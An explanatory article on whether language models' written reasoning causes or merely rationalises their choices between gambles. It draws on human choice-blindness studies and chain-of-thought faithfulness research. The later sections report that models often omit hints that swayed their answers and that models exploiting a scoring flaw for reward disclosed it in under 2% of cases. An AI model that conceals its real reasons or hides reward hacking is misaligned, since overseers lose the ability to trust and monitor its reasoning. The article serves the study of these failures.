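# Post Hoc Rationalisation in Language Models' Risky Choices

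## What it means for a stated reason to cause a choice

Post hoc rationalisation means giving reasons for a choice that something else had already determined. Suppose a language model must choose between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. It writes a few sentences about the value of certainty and then takes the $40. Those sentences may have caused the choice. But the model might have taken the $40 whatever it wrote, for example because that option was listed first, in which case the sentences only defend the choice.

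A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought. Although this text comes before the answer, it can still be post hoc if the model was going to give that answer anyway. Readers easily take it for a record of how the model reached its answer, as do many researchers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, sorted 1,000 papers that work with chains of thought and estimated that 21.7% of them depend on the text reflecting the model's actual reasoning, either in their methods or in a claim about safety.

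### Forty dollars or a coin flip

The offer is a risky choice, meaning that at least one option has an uncertain outcome and the chooser reads or learns the odds. The gamble's expected value, or probability-weighted average payoff, is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. A risk-neutral chooser considers only expected value and gambles. A risk-averse chooser will accept a lower expected value for less uncertainty, and might well take the $40.

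This decision depends on how risk-averse the chooser is. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the same offer to introduce the kind of caution they want to train into AI agents. An agent that takes a sure $40 should presumably still gamble if the sure amount drops to $5, so they need a number for what the gamble is worth to the agent. Economists use the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that a chooser values exactly as much as the gamble.

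Calculating it takes a utility function, a curve that converts amounts of money into how much the chooser values them. Dhoot and colleagues use one with constant absolute risk aversion:

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

Here x is an amount in dollars, and α is a coefficient that grows with the chooser's dislike of risk. The curve flattens as it rises, so each further dollar adds less than the one before. With α at 0.01 per dollar, $100 has a utility of −e^(−1), or about −0.368, and winning nothing has a utility of −1. The gamble yields each of these half the time, which makes its expected utility 0.5 × (−0.368) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.684. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount with that same utility. Setting −e^(−0.01x) equal to −0.684 gives x = −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. For any gamble X the formula is

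CE(X) = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)]

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. This chooser takes the gamble over a sure $37 and turns it down for a sure $39. Offered $40, it takes the money, by a margin of about $2.

If the coefficient is halved to 0.005, the gamble is worth about $44, so the chooser gambles. The choice switches at a coefficient of roughly 0.008. Two consistent choosers with similar attitudes to risk can therefore answer this question differently. (The word "constant" in the name means that existing wealth makes no difference, so adding $1,000 to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly $1,000.) A coefficient of 0.01 does not make a chooser timid, either. In another case from Dhoot and colleagues, the agent can choose $5 for sure or a 75% chance of $600. The gamble has an expected value of $450 and, by the formula, a certainty equivalent of about $138,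 so the agent should readily take it.

### From question to answer, one token at a time

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it processes everything on the page so far, the question as well as its own earlier output, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set the rule out for a choice between options:

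P(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where sᵢ is the score of token i and τ, the temperature, controls how much randomness enters. The program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the page and starts again. Say the temperature is 1 and only two tokens are in play, one for the gamble and one for the sure $40. If the gamble's token scores 0.85 higher, the model gambles about 70% of the time. The same question can thus get different answers on different runs, which is why experimenters run it many times and report rates.

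Buchanan and Foster showed twelve models investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a measure of risk, and required them to reply with a single letter, which left no room to reason. All twelve were risk averse, with a nearly fourfold spread between the least and the most averse. So a model can have a systematic attitude to a gamble before it writes any justification. If the same model then writes three paragraphs of reasoning and makes the same choice, the reasoning may have had no effect on that choice.

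A reason stated before the answer can influence the choice because the model processes it when computing every later token, including the answer. But the model also continues to process the question. Anything in the question that sways the model, such as the order of the options, can therefore affect the answer directly as well as through the sentences it causes the model to write.

Some researchers look inside the model for a decision that precedes the text. A model computes its scores in a series of layers, and the numbers it produces at a given layer and position in the text are its activations. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, says that a model performs billions of computations for every word and that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read one property from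 activations. Researchers could build one for the $40 decision by running the model on many gambles, saving the activations at the last token of each question, labelling each run with the choice that followed, and fitting the probe to predict the label. If the probe then predicts choices on new gambles, information about the coming choice was present before the reasoning began.

Prediction alone doesn't show that the model uses that information. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a study of when models decide to call a software tool, uses the usual method. The researchers average the activations over one group of examples and subtract the average over a contrasting group. They then add a multiple of the difference to push the model towards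 the behaviour, or subtract it to push the model away. For gambles, the groups would be runs that end in the gamble and runs that end in the $40. A large enough push in any direction may disturb a model, so *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares steering along the probe's direction with equally large pushes at right angles to it.

The direction in a model's activations that best detects a concept (probing) may not be the one that best changes it (steering). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models and found that the best probing and steering directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A failed attempt to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model had made no early decision.

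### Text dependence and report accuracy

A model's stated reasons can be "real" in two senses, and each needs its own test. Text dependence is how much the choice changes when a researcher edits the written reasoning but leaves the question the same. Report accuracy is how well the written reasoning describes the factors that influenced the choice. To measure accuracy, a researcher edits the question to find out which features change the choice, then checks whether those features appear in the reasoning. Either property can be high while the other is low.

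Suppose a model calculates in its text that a gamble averages $50, notes that this is more than the sure $40, and gambles. When a researcher changes the written 50% to 30%, the calculated average falls to $30 and the model takes the sure $40 instead. In other runs, changes to the odds and payoffs in the question change the model's choice, while changes to order and wording do not. This model scores high on both counts, and its text is what most readers imagine a chain of thought to be.

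Suppose the model makes the same comparison internally before writing anything, then writes that $50 beats $40. Report accuracy is high, because the explanation is true and names the factors that decided the choice. Text dependence is low, because replacing the explanation with an argument for caution would not change the choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* would count this as post-hoc reasoning, because it defines the term purely by whether the model's answer was fixed before the chain of thought. Rationalisation, as used here, also requires that the model chose on grounds other than the ones it stated, so this case does not qualify.

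Rationalisation is plainest when both properties are low, as when the list order decided the choice, the text appeals to prudence, and swapping in a different text does not change the choice. Psychologists use the term confabulation when people sincerely give a false account of their own reasons. In choice blindness experiments, for example, people explain a choice without noticing that it is not the one they made. Applied to a model, the term describes the output without implying that the model is sincere or insincere.

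A model's answer can depend heavily on its written reasoning even when that reasoning is not an accurate account of why the model chose the answer. The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* explains how this can happen. At every sentence, a model can choose among several facts to raise or doubts to pursue. A hidden influence might raise the chance of a sentence that favours one answer from 5% to 10%. No single sentence looks odd, but the small shifts add up over a long text, which then leads the model to that answer. Editing the text changes the answer, although the text never mentions the influence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction, noting that text can causally affect behaviour without straightforwardly explaining the model's internals.

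Researchers disagree about what to call this last case. For Barez and colleagues, an explanation is faithful only if its steps are relevant to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on them, it discloses every critical cause, and its reasoning is sound. A text shaped by an influence it never names fails the disclosure condition. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a short narrative of an enormous, distributed computation has to leave things out, and that an incomplete account may still reflect how the model reached its answer. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Someone who wants to predict what the model will do when the order of the options changes needs the explanation to mention the order effect, so omitting it is a serious fault. Someone watching an AI agent for signs of a harmful plan may care more about dependence, meaning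 that the agent cannot carry out the plan without writing it down. Disclosure and dependence both affect monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from what it writes and does.

How well reasoning fits an answer is a poor guide to whether it caused the answer, because a text can argue well for a conclusion it had no part in producing. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, treats fit and causal influence as separate requirements and expects a model to meet both. Similarity inside the model is also a poor guide to causal influence. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal concepts active when a model answered maths, logic and science questions directly with those active when it answered after a chain of thought. High overlap raised the chance that the shared concepts had a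 large effect on the answer by only 8% over the baseline. Measuring that effect required removing the concepts and observing what happened to the answer.

### An order effect that travels through the text

An example with invented figures shows how to measure text dependence. A model chooses many times between the sure $40 and the gamble. It takes the gamble 70% of the time when the gamble is listed first and 50% of the time when it is listed second, so order changes the rate by 20 percentage points. A researcher collects the reasoning the model wrote when the gamble came first, pastes it into prompts that list the gamble second, and lets the model continue to an answer. The rate rises from 50% to 65%. When the researcher pastes reasoning from the gamble-second prompts into prompts that list the gamble first, the rate falls from 70% to 55%.

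| Order in the prompt | Reasoning written with the gamble first | Reasoning written with the gamble second |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble first | 70% | 55% |
| Gamble second | 65% | 50% |

With the gamble second in the prompt, changing only the reasoning adds 15 points, so 15 of the 20 points are due to the text. Changing only the prompt, while keeping the reasoning the model wrote with the gamble second, adds 5 points that are not due to a change in the text. Zaman and Srivastava use the same arithmetic for prompts with and without a hint about the answer. They call the effect through the text the natural indirect effect and the other the natural direct effect. The invented numbers here add up to 20, but real ones may not, because the two effects can interact. For example, an argument for the gamble may influence the choice more when the gamble also comes first in the prompt.

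The order of the options can affect the choice through the reasoning even if the text contains no mention of order. The pasted reasoning might include the statements that $50 is more than $40 and that a loss would leave the chooser no poorer than before. Both statements are correct, but the model may have been more likely to make them because it read the gamble first. Text dependence is then substantial, while report accuracy about order is zero. Showing that the model never mentions the order effect therefore does not show that the reasoning had no effect on the choice.

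If the pasted text ends with "so I will take the gamble", the model may just copy the conclusion, so the experimenter has to cut the text off before that conclusion. If the text says "Option A" and the options have changed places, the label refers to the wrong option. With 100 runs per condition, the 15-point difference would have a standard error of about 7 points, so a researcher would want several hundred runs before dividing the effect into shares.

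The order of options can affect a model's choice. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between two gambles. Order strongly influenced conversational models, meaning those without special training in mathematical reasoning, but had almost no effect on reasoning models. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports a small effect in a task about reducing risks, where one decision model ranked a particular option last in 95.2% of runs with the answers in one order and in 100% with the order reversed.

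### Why gambles make a useful and difficult test

Much of what a model writes about a gamble can be checked. Its expected values are either right or wrong, and although its appeals to caution are vaguer, an experimenter can test them by varying the sure amount. A model that declines the gamble for a sure $40 because it is cautious, with a coefficient of 0.01, should accept the gamble when the sure amount is $35. If it gives the same reason at $35 and still declines, then either it is more cautious than that coefficient implies or the stated reason does not govern its choices, and the experimenter can find out which by making further offers. Dhoot and colleagues included gambles close to the point of indifference to see whether models had learned the intended degree of caution. One of their trained models, from Google's Gemma family, answered without calculating and was over-cautious on every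 one of these gambles.

The same method measures hidden influences in dollars. If a model switches to the sure option at $38 when the gamble is listed second, but only at $43 when it is listed first (invented figures again), then listing the gamble first raises the switching point by $5. The experimenter has to choose offers near the switching point. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models ranked it higher. Presentation affected their choices only where the options were nearly equal in value.

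Near the switching point, though, it is also easiest to justify either choice. A model that takes the $40 can cite prudence, a model that gambles can cite the $50 average payoff, and neither has made a mistake. In a geometry problem, by contrast, a model that distorts its reasoning to reach a wrong answer usually has to write down a false step, which a reader can find. Buchanan and Foster explain in economic terms that when ends conflict, preference settles the trade-off and no choice is correct in the abstract.

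Models readily give both justifications. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write out its reasoning before predicting how people choose between gambles. Its two most common moves were calculating expected value and invoking risk aversion, each making up about 29% to 36% of its separate thoughts. The researchers then retrained it on artificial choices that always maximised expected value. Risk aversion played no part in those choices, but the model still mentioned it occasionally, possibly because its instructions still described the choices as human. So when a model gives a sensible reason about risk, that is little evidence that the reason affected its answer.

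Another difficulty is that models may have seen the best-known gambles from psychology in their training data, as *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A model may then reproduce the textbook explanation along with the textbook choice. Ge and colleagues wrote gambles that resemble the classics without copying them. Their study also shows that asking for reasons itself influences a model's choices, so comparing choices with and without reasons is not enough to isolate the effect of the reasons. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to choosing by expected value, and asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. The study did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining after it, so its results do not show how much of the shift came from the reasons and how much from the request.

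## Experiments on the reasons people give

People also respond to the order of options and then leave it out of their explanations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe two studies they ran in shops under the guise of a consumer survey. In one, 378 passers-by picked the best of four nightgowns. In the other, 52 picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People favoured the items on the right, and they chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers raised it.

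Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for their reasons rarely consult a memory of how they decided. Instead, people use theories shared by most of those around them to judge what would normally lead someone to make such a choice. For example, most people would accept sheerness or weave as a reason to like a pair of stockings, but not the pair's position on a table. If this is right, outsiders who only read a description of an experiment should give much the same explanations as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson tested this in several studies, and the outsiders' guesses closely matched the participants' reports, including their mistakes.

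People can deny a real influence, and they can also cite one that had no effect. In another of their studies, 75 students predicted how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Some read a description that said the shocks would do "no permanent damage". The phrase made no difference to the predictions, yet most of the students who had read it said that it had affected theirs, and those who had not tended to say that it would have made them more willing to accept shocks.

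On this account, a person can explain a choice correctly without drawing on any knowledge of how they made it. Someone who turns down a gamble out of caution may name caution as the reason only because that is the reason people usually give.

Nisbett and Wilson list several weaknesses in their own evidence. Position may have been only one of several causes, so a shopper who gave a different reason could have named a more important cause. Some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. Interviewers asked their questions seconds or minutes after the choice, so the studies don't show what people could report if they paid attention to a decision while making it. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they add that their own guesses about which factors would matter were no better than their subjects'.

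### Swapped faces

The preference for the right-most stockings shows that position influenced some shoppers, but not which ones, so Nisbett and Wilson could not show that any one shopper's explanation was false. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to test individuals. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face that the person had rejected, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

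Participants caught 13% of the swaps on the spot. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. In most of the other cases, people gave reasons for a choice they had not made, an effect the researchers named choice blindness. Some reasons could only have been invented, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said he liked the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photo. Others could only have come from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face in the photo they were holding was solemn.

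Three raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, scored them for emotion, detail and certainty. Explanations of real and swapped choices received similar scores on all three. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) then looked for differences in the wording of 391 new explanations. They counted hedges, pauses, laughter, pronouns and verb tenses, among other features. Two of roughly 50 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. When people spoke at length, they used slightly more nouns and more positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from the 2005 experiment, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three such results in 50.

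One interpretation, which Johansson and colleagues call radical, is that people also make up their explanations of real choices. The result may instead reflect how general the explanations were. The researchers could not tie many of them to either face, and a person could say "nice eyes" whether they remembered that reason or had just thought of it. A test of where explanations come from needs options that differ in ways people will mention.

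### Swapped pension funds

McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, recruited 100 people in Ireland, of whom 98 finished, to build pension portfolios with hypothetical money. Each participant worked through up to five brochures from fictional companies, each listing ten to twelve funds from low to high risk. For each brochure, the participant chose three to six funds, divided a contribution among them, and handed back the brochure and answer sheet. About five seconds later, the portfolio appeared on a screen, and the experimenter asked for the reasons for each fund.

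In the second round the experimenters secretly replaced one fund with another of similar type and risk. In the fourth they replaced one with a fund that was much riskier or much safer. Of the 98 participants, 24 (24.5%) noticed the similar swap. The experiment ended for anyone who noticed, so only 74 people went on to the dissimilar swap, and 33.8% of them noticed it. McLaughlin and Somerville also give a higher estimate of 50%, which assumes that the 24 who noticed the similar swap would have noticed the dissimilar one too. Even on that assumption, half the participants accepted a fund with a very different level of risk as their own choice.

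That left 115 usable explanations of funds that people had not chosen and did not report as wrong. Three raters sorted them by content.

| What the explanation contained | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the fund originally chosen | 71 | 61.7% |
| Some detail that contradicted the original choice | 16 | 13.9% |
| Substantial detail that fitted only the replacement | 7 | 6.1% |
| A remark about several funds at once | 6 | 5.2% |
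| Nothing coherent or relevant | 10 | 8.7% |
| No explanation | 5 | 4.3% |

One participant, who had chosen a low-risk fund of American and European bonds but was then shown an Asian fund in its place, gave the boom in Asia as a reason. This is the kind of confabulation that the face experiments made famous. Another participant had also chosen a bond fund but was shown a biotechnology fund. This person used the new fund's name but described the original one, saying that it held European government bonds, was still very safe and invested only in developed countries.

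Explanations that fitted the fund participants had picked were about three times as common as confabulation, at 62% against 20%. With the brochures gone, participants could describe that fund only from memory. They remembered what they had wanted but didn't notice that the name no longer matched. This counts against the idea that people simply made up reasons to suit whatever was in front of them, since most explanations would then have fitted the fund on the screen. McLaughlin and Somerville therefore see signs of unstable preferences in the 20% who confabulated, and attribute much of the remaining effect to inattention to the details of particular funds.

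The 62% figure is probably too high. The raters were told to be cautious about calling anything a confabulation, so they did not count a remark that suited both funds, as "I wanted something low-risk" would after a similar swap. They also agreed with one another on only 71% of the explanations.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the pension study did not test which features of a fund affected people's choices. It shows that explanations often preserve information from the original decision, but it does not measure how accurately people reported their reasons. A person may correctly recall that a fund was safe and still have picked it because its name was familiar. The brochures also described risk in words, without odds, so nobody could check an explanation against an expected value.

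Each extra minute participants spent building a portfolio raised their chance of noticing a swap by about 4 percentage points, and each additional correct answer on a financial knowledge quiz raised it by 8. Each additional fund in the portfolio lowered it by 6. Attitude to risk made no detectable difference, although McLaughlin and Somerville had expected cautious people to be more vigilant. People who already had a pension were 25 points less likely to notice, possibly because the task interested them less. No money was at stake, and the researchers call for experiments with real financial consequences.

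### Noticing a swap and keeping quiet

People may notice a swap without objecting to it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this by having 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, with 8 of 30 choices swapped. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps, so many still looked like cases of choice blindness. The researchers then revealed the trick and gave a surprise memory test, asking participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. Participants identified 84% of the swapped pairs and, on average, wrongly picked fewer than one other pair each.

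Ten people had never objected during the experiment, and they did as well on the memory test as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the swapped pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway. They knew these explanations were false, so the explanations do not count as confabulation. Pupil measurements support this account. Pupils widen with surprise, and participants' pupils widened at swapped pictures even on trials where they raised no objection.

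The result was weaker for black-and-white faces like those in the original experiments. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants later recognised only 29% of the face swaps they had let pass, compared with 83% for the photographs. Faces are harder to remember, so some people may really have missed those swaps. Recognising a swap after the reveal does not prove that a person noticed it at the time. People also readily blame a wrong picture on the computer or a slip of their own finger, which they cannot do with a good card trick.

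Grassi and colleagues also counted a clear reference to the original choice as a sign that the person had noticed the swap, whereas McLaughlin and Somerville counted such answers as failures to notice. If all 71 of those answers were reclassified as detections, the share of pension swaps detected would rise to nearly three quarters. That is an upper limit, because some of the answers were ambiguous and because a person can describe the fund they remember without realising that the screen shows a different one. Still, the reported rate of choice blindness depends heavily on how researchers classify people's answers.

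When people do misreport a choice, their preference may have been weak. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, recorded brain activity from 30 people who watched an overlaid face and spiral and freely decided which to attend to. A computer estimated each choice from the recording and showed it to the participant, but on a quarter of trials it showed the other object. Participants then reported which object they had attended to and how sure they were.

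Their reports agreed with the recording 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. False feedback also made confidence misleading. Participants who felt sure were right 46% of the time, compared with 66% for those who felt unsure. The confident errors tended to follow trials on which the brain signal pointed only weakly and inconsistently to one object. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence about their choice with outside cues, and rely on the cues when the internal evidence is poor.

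This would help explain why choice blindness is rare for familiar brands and firmly held opinions. It also suggests that a person close to indifference between $40 and a gamble would be easy to mislead about which one they took, though nobody in this experiment chose between gambles. The participants reported what they had chosen but gave no reasons. The computer's readings were about 78% accurate in training, so some of the apparent errors may have been the computer's. The researchers checked for this and found that it did not explain their main results.

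People can be less confident in a false report than in a true one. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) surveyed people online before a presidential election in Argentina and reversed some of their answers. Participants left 55% of the reversed answers uncorrected, but they expressed less confidence in them than in their real answers. At the end, the researchers told participants that their opinions were closer to those of the candidate they opposed. About 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a group whose answers the researchers had left alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

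### What players know in the Iowa gambling task

In all these experiments, people explain their choice after making it, and the question is whether the explanation describes the choice correctly. The Iowa gambling task raises the question of whether people start making good choices before they know anything that could justify them.

A player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in two of the decks pays $100, and every card in the other two pays $50, but some cards also carry a loss. Over ten cards from a $100 deck, a player wins $1,000 and loses $1,250, an average loss of $25 per card. Over ten cards from a $50 deck, a player wins $500 and loses $250, an average gain of $25 per card. Players know none of this at the start and have to learn it by drawing cards.

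Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, periodically interrupted the game to ask players what they knew and felt about it. On average, healthy players reported a hunch about the decks by around the 50th card and could explain the game by about the 80th. Bechara and colleagues held that players had begun to favour the good decks before the hunch. Players also began to sweat before drawing from a bad deck. The researchers took the sweating as a sign of somatic markers, emotional signals from the body that steer decisions and may do so unconsciously. If they were right, the explanation a player gave at the 80th card would justify a strategy the player had already adopted for other reasons.

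Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions were too vague. A player with a tentative idea about the decks may not volunteer it when someone asks what is going on. They gave 20 students the original questions and obtained the original results. Another 20 answered a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and to name the one they would keep if they could draw from only one. It also asked for each deck's usual win, the number of losses to expect in ten cards and the average size of a loss. From the last three answers the researchers calculated what the player should expect from each deck:

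expected net = usual win − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

A player who remembers winning $100 on every card and losing an average of $250 on five cards in ten should expect to lose an average of $25 per card (100 − 0.5 × 250 = −25), which is correct for a $100 deck.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. The cards come in a fixed order, and the $100 decks are ahead early in the game, so a player who draws from them then is responding sensibly to the results so far. Maia and McClelland therefore counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks with the best average in that player's own experience.

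With these changes, players generally did not choose well before they knew which decks were best. From the first interruption, after 20 cards, most players could identify one of the best decks. More players knew which decks were best than drew from them, perhaps because some were still exploring or taking risks. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that would justify the choice. Apart from a few early draws that were probably lucky, only two players ever chose well without being able to give such figures. One seemed to be drawing at random, and the other gave a sound reason in words.

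Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). They accepted that hunches come earlier than they had reported, and that asking people what they know is a poor way to detect unconscious knowledge. They denied that this damages their hypothesis, which concerns emotion and does not require emotional signals to be unconscious. Their main evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Several of these patients worked out which decks were bad but kept drawing from them, and did not sweat before a risky draw, as healthy players did. Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured skin responses.

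Maia and McClelland have the stronger case on whether healthy players choose well before they can say why, because their better questions revealed knowledge that the earlier study had missed. But they do not show that players used this knowledge. As they point out, players may have worked out the figures only when answering the questionnaire. The patients could give a correct reason to avoid a deck and still draw from it. Being able to state a good reason, even at the moment of choosing, therefore does not establish that the reason guides the choice.

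### When people describe their choices accurately

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies, with 1,144 people, that measured how accurately people report the reasons for their choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate how much weight each person had given to each attribute, then compared these weights with the ones people reported.

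The two sets of weights agreed closely. The correlation between them, where 1 would be perfect agreement, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also said which of three mental shortcuts they had used, if any. Between 35% and 47% got the whole combination right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

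Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's test, comparing people's reports with the guesses of outsiders. Each outsider saw all the choices that one participant had made and earned a bonus for describing that person's method accurately. The outsiders' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own. So participants seem to have known something about their decisions that outsiders could not infer from common theories or from the choices themselves. This would surprise many specialists, since 147 decision scientists who were told about the study of homes predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for participants, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

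Earlier studies may have underestimated how accurately people report their reasons, because they compared the reports with a model in which everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants did so. Researchers could make the same mistake with gambles. A person who says "I only looked at the chance of winning nothing" may be right, but a researcher who assumes that people calculate expected values would mark the statement as wrong.

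These findings are compatible with the stocking study. Participants saw the attributes in a table, and all of them were sensible reasons to prefer a home or a film. The researchers also told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing. They shuffled the order of the two options but did not test whether people were aware of any effect it had. People may therefore be good at reporting how much the obvious considerations counted but bad at reporting influences that nobody would regard as a reason. A gamble involves both, since its odds and payoffs are obvious considerations while its place in the list is not. None of the five studies used gambles, so how well people would report each kind of factor when choosing between gambles is unknown.

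### From people to models

Researchers can apply methods from much of this work to language models, and some have already run choice-blindness tests on models and on people who label AI answers. Comparing a chooser's report with an outsider's guess is especially useful because models readily produce plausible reasons for risky choices. The Iowa dispute suggests that researchers should ask specific questions before concluding that a chooser does not know something, and the pension study shows that results can depend heavily on the rules for classifying answers.

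Models are easier to study than people in one respect. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position only across many shoppers, because a shopper who had already compared the stockings could not judge them afresh. An experimenter can repeat a choice hundreds of times with a model that has no memory of earlier trials, and so measure the effect of position on that particular model.

Accepting a swap is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge in a model than in a person. When McLaughlin and Somerville replaced a fund on the screen, participants still remembered the original, and most of their explanations drew on that memory. If an experimenter edits a conversation to record the gamble instead of the $40 and runs the model on the edited text, the model has no separate memory of its first answer. It can only work out from the question which option it would prefer now. Models also have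 no clear counterpart to the embarrassment that may have kept some shoppers from admitting that position affected their choice.

The most important difference is timing. Explaining a choice afterwards cannot change it, so the human experiments are most relevant to explanations that a model writes after its answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it. Its closest human counterpart is thinking aloud while deciding, which Morris and colleagues suggest as a subject for future studies. An explanation written after one answer can also affect the next. If an agent takes the $40 and then writes that it values certainty, that sentence is part of its input when another gamble comes up in the same conversation.

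## Influences on a model's choice that its reasons leave out

Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment can be adapted for language models with little change. An experimenter alters something in the prompt that should not matter, measures how much this shifts the model's choices over many runs, and checks whether the model mentions the alteration in its reasons. This tests whether the model accurately reports what influenced its choice, not whether the choice depends on the text of its reasoning, because the experimenter doesn't edit that text.

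The rate at which a model discloses an influence is hard to interpret without knowing how often the influence changed its choice, because a model can accurately leave out an influence that made no difference. Suppose that adding the words "most people take this one" beside a gamble raises a model's rate of gambling from 50% to 70% (invented figures). In 100 runs with the remark, the model gambles 70 times, but it would have taken about 50 of those gambles anyway. The remark made the difference in only about 20 of the 70, so a model that cited it in 29% of them could be reporting with perfect accuracy.

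### Hints about the answer

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions in which the correct option was always (A), then asked a new question. The pattern made the models more likely to choose (A), but their explanations systematically failed to mention it. In *Unfaithful explanations in chain of thought prompting*, Turpin added that the results were not grounds for rejecting chains of thought entirely, because researchers had not yet tried very hard to get models to produce accurate ones.

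Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a similar test of two reasoning models. The prompt contained a hint about the answer, sometimes correct and sometimes deliberately wrong. Anthropic reports that when the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Further training raised this rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on another, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. When models learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring to earn reward, they disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. The models could answer these questions without reasoning at length, so the rates may not apply to tasks that require it.

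These rates are low, but higher than those of ordinary chat models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared reasoning models from three developers with seven models that had no reasoning training. The seven rarely mentioned the cue that had influenced their answer. The reasoning models did so more often, though the rate varied widely from one cue to another.

Later work still finds many omissions. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted the influence into the model's own chain of thought, as a sentence such as "I should avoid Lincoln". DeepSeek R1 disclosed the influence in 35.3% of cases when the inserted hint was plausible and 5.1% when it was extreme. The smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 14.2% and 1.0% of cases. Anthropic has said that its more recent models no longer use hints placed in the prompt, which would leave the original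 test with nothing to detect. Other researchers, however, report that the test still mostly works.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models ordered to disclose hints also reported hints that did not exist, so the instruction is not a simple remedy for omissions. Nisbett and Wilson's students made a similar error in saying that a phrase had affected them when it had not. Counting only omissions would miss this error, so a fair test of report accuracy also needs prompts without a hint.

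### Details in a loan application

A hint about the answer is unusual in a prompt, and models may treat it differently from the incidental details of ordinary work. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for the influence of such details on seven models that screened job candidates, loan applicants and university applicants. Lending resembles a gamble because the borrower may not repay, but the files did not include odds.

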